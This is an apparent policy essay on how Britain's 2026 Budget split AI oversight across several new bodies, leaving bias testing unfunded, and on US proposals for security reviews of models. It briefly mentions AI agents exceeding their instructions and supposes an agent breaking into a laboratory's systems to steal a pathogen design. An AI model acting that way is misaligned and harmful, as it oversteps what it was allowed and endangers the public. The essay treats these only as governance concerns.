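The October 2026 Budget gave Britain several AI bodies, where it had mostly relied on one. According to HM Treasury, £100 million will pay for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and monitor biological threats in partnership with Google DeepMind and the London company Basecamp Research. An AI Economics Institute will receive an additional £23 million over three years to study how AI affects productivity, jobs and living standards. The National Agentic Security Unit has £40 million to deal with incidents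 where AI agents exceed their instructions. UK AISI keeps its broad remit and receives an extra £120 million.

This is less like the financial split than it seems, because Parliament took a task away from the FSA and gave it to the Bank of England, while the Treasury took nothing from UK AISI. The new lab will look for outbreaks and dangerous pathogens, but UK AISI's staff test whether a chatbot helps someone make a pathogen, so UK AISI will presumably keep its own biologists. The agentic unit will respond after an incident, whereas UK AISI studies beforehand whether models are likely to cause one. Only the economics institute gives a frequent social harm, the loss of jobs, to specialists who do not have to compete with security researchers for money. UK AISI has touched on that subject in its pilot study of productivity, and its managers could now reasonably leave it alone.

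Bias has no such home. When Kyle removed it from the institute's remit, he pointed to the department's work on AI assurance. But techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade association, notes that the government's plan for independent assurance still has no dedicated funding line. techUK is a partner in that plan and wants it funded, so it is not neutral, but the lack of a budget is easy to check. Britain's equality and data protection regulators can act against an employer whose software discriminates, but they mostly do so after the harm, and they do not have UK AISI's early access to models or its technical staff. A harm can therefore be a regulator's formal responsibility even though nobody with the skills to test for it is doing so.

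Each new body also adds a boundary where responsibility can be unclear. An AI agent that broke into a laboratory's computers and stole the design of a pathogen would concern the agentic unit, the biosecurity lab, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre. Similar gaps between the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA remained until Northern Rock failed. Ministers have so far announced funding and purposes for the AI bodies, but no legal rule like the one that settles disputes between the two financial regulators. Small bodies are also easier to close. A future chancellor could easily save money by closing an economics institute that receives a few million pounds a year, whereas cutting one subject inside a large institute takes more effort and may meet resistance from the staff.

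But when one body handles several harms, work on the lower-priority ones can dwindle before anyone announces a decision. UK AISI's staff had largely stopped testing for bias before Kyle removed it from the remit in February 2025, and many older duties shrank after the agencies merged into the Department of Homeland Security. Closing a separate body is at least a public act that its supporters can oppose.

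Some Americans want to separate the work in the other direction, by taking security tests away from the civilian centre. In November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to give the National Security Agency their most powerful models before release, for a review of up to 30 days that could be extended. The reviews would cover serious cyber threats and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A powerful agency would then be responsible for the rare dangers and have a legal right to review the models. The centre might have more room for other harms, but it would lose the subjects that have kept both parties interested in it.

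*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) proposes a compromise in response to plans for an industry-funded body that would test advanced models. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, so between them they have worked on both sides of the divide. The proposal would separate writing safety standards, building test equipment and running the tests, and would forbid companies to pay for the standards. For the testing, it would pair an organisation that can do classified research, such as RAND, with one that defends civil rights, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, and protect funding for assessing effects on people's rights. The paper warns that the public would not trust a body that examined only "what companies and security agencies fear".

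A protected fund comes closer than a list of duties to providing what OSHA's health inspectors lacked, because managers could not spend it on work that is easier to count. It would also keep the civil rights testers near the models, which Britain's arrangement does not. But Congress would have to set money aside for work on discrimination, a subject on which the two parties are far apart.
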